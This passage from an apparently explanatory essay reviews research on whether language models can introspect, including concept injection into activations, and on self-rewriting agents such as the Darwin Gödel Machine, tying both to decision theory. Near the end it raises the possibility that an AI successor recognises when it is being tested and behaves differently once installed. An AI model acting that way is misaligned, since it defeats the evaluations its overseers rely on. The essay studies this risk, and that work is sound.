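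Training can improve a third kind of knowledge, about what influences a particular answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. Afterwards, they were much better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answer. The paper doesn't claim that the models did this by introspection.

### Can language models detect their own internal states?

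The tickle defence requires an agent to know its present desires, which is different from predicting what it will do. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a test closer to this kind of self-knowledge, in which Lindsey changed a model's internal state and asked the model about it. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations that a word such as "bread" produces, subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. Lindsey told the model in the prompt that researchers might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one.

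Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 both noticed the injection and identified the concept about 20% of the time. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before naming the concept, so it could not simply have read the answer in its own output. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting concepts did not make the model more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward "yes" does not explain the result.

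Lindsey also tested whether models know what they intended. He inserted an out-of-place word into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. It was more likely to accept the word as intentional if he had also injected the corresponding concept into its activations before the word appeared. This suggests the model was using its earlier internal state to judge whether it had meant to write the word, and that someone able to alter that state could mislead it.

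Later work supports the basic finding but raises doubts about what the models detect. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. Two open models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often classified these trials as injections too. Given a choice between an injection, a manipulated prompt and no manipulation, Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance and Qwen-3-32B mostly chose "no manipulation". Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may detect only that something is unusual. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) similarly finds that models can detect an anomaly without reliably identifying its content.

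Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found more sensitivity to content. A Qwen model detected 0.3% of injections by default, but 39.9% after reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, while false alarms rose by 0.6%. Its guesses about which of nine concepts had been present carried 1.05 bits of information, up from 0.61. Perfect identification would carry about 3.17 bits, so the guesses reflected the content only weakly.

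*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces detection to features inside the network that respond to many kinds of disturbance and switch off other features that normally produce the answer "no". Separate mechanisms in later layers identify the concept. Disabling the model's tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Low scores on these tests may therefore partly reflect how developers train models to talk about themselves, rather than a permanent limit on what models can detect.

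Even the higher rate would not make the tickle defence work in the smoking example. If an agent could detect its craving 20% of the time and had no false alarms, it would detect nothing in 90% of cases. In those cases, its chance of cancer would be 39% if it smoked and 9% if it abstained, almost the same as without introspection, and EDT would recommend abstaining. With 63.8% detection and 7.3% false alarms, EDT would recommend abstaining whether or not the agent detected a craving. These are only illustrations, because an injected concept is not a natural desire, which may be easier or harder to detect. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed.

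### What self-rewriting programs know about their changes

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, sets a very high standard for self-knowledge because it rewrites itself only after proving that the change would increase its expected utility. It can rewrite any of its software, including the part that searches for proofs.

A proof gives the machine a strong reason to trust a change if the machine's axioms correctly describe its hardware, environment and goals. But Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal theory capable of basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, so the machine may have to pass up rewrites that would help. In practice, nobody knows how to prove that a change to an agent built on a large language model will help in an environment as complicated as the internet.

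*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) replaces proof with testing. Its system keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round, it selects some of them, has each modify its own code to produce a new agent, and tests the new agents on programming tasks. It keeps a variety of working agents, including some with lower scores, because a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants. During the experiment, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which consists of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

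The agents could rewrite their own tools, instructions and ways of organising work, but not the language model that generated their decisions or the process that selected agents from the archive. Most of what produced their behaviour therefore stayed fixed. An agent could read all the code it was allowed to change, but it could not learn from that code what the model would do.

Test scores also give weaker grounds for a change than a proof does. Suppose an older and a newer agent each have a 50% chance of solving any given task, and we test both on 60 tasks. By luck alone, the newer agent will score at least five percentage points higher about a third of the time.

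Other self-rewriting systems use different methods. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine approximates the original Gödel machine by guiding its search with the performance of whole family lines of agents. Live-SWE-Agent modifies its own tools while working on a problem, and Gödel Agent changes its own code as it runs. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) continues the series with a method called comparative evolution.

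A program can learn things about its successor through testing that it could not find out about itself. It can't finish a full simulation of its present decision before making it, but it can run a successor in Newcomb's problem as many times as it likes before installing it. If the successor one-boxes in 100 independent trials, the program can be fairly confident that it does so more than 97% of the time, because a successor that one-boxed less often would have less than a 5% chance of passing every trial. This inference assumes that the successor behaves the same way in trials as after installation. A successor that can recognise a trial might behave differently. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their controls can't detect whether models recognise that they are being evaluated.
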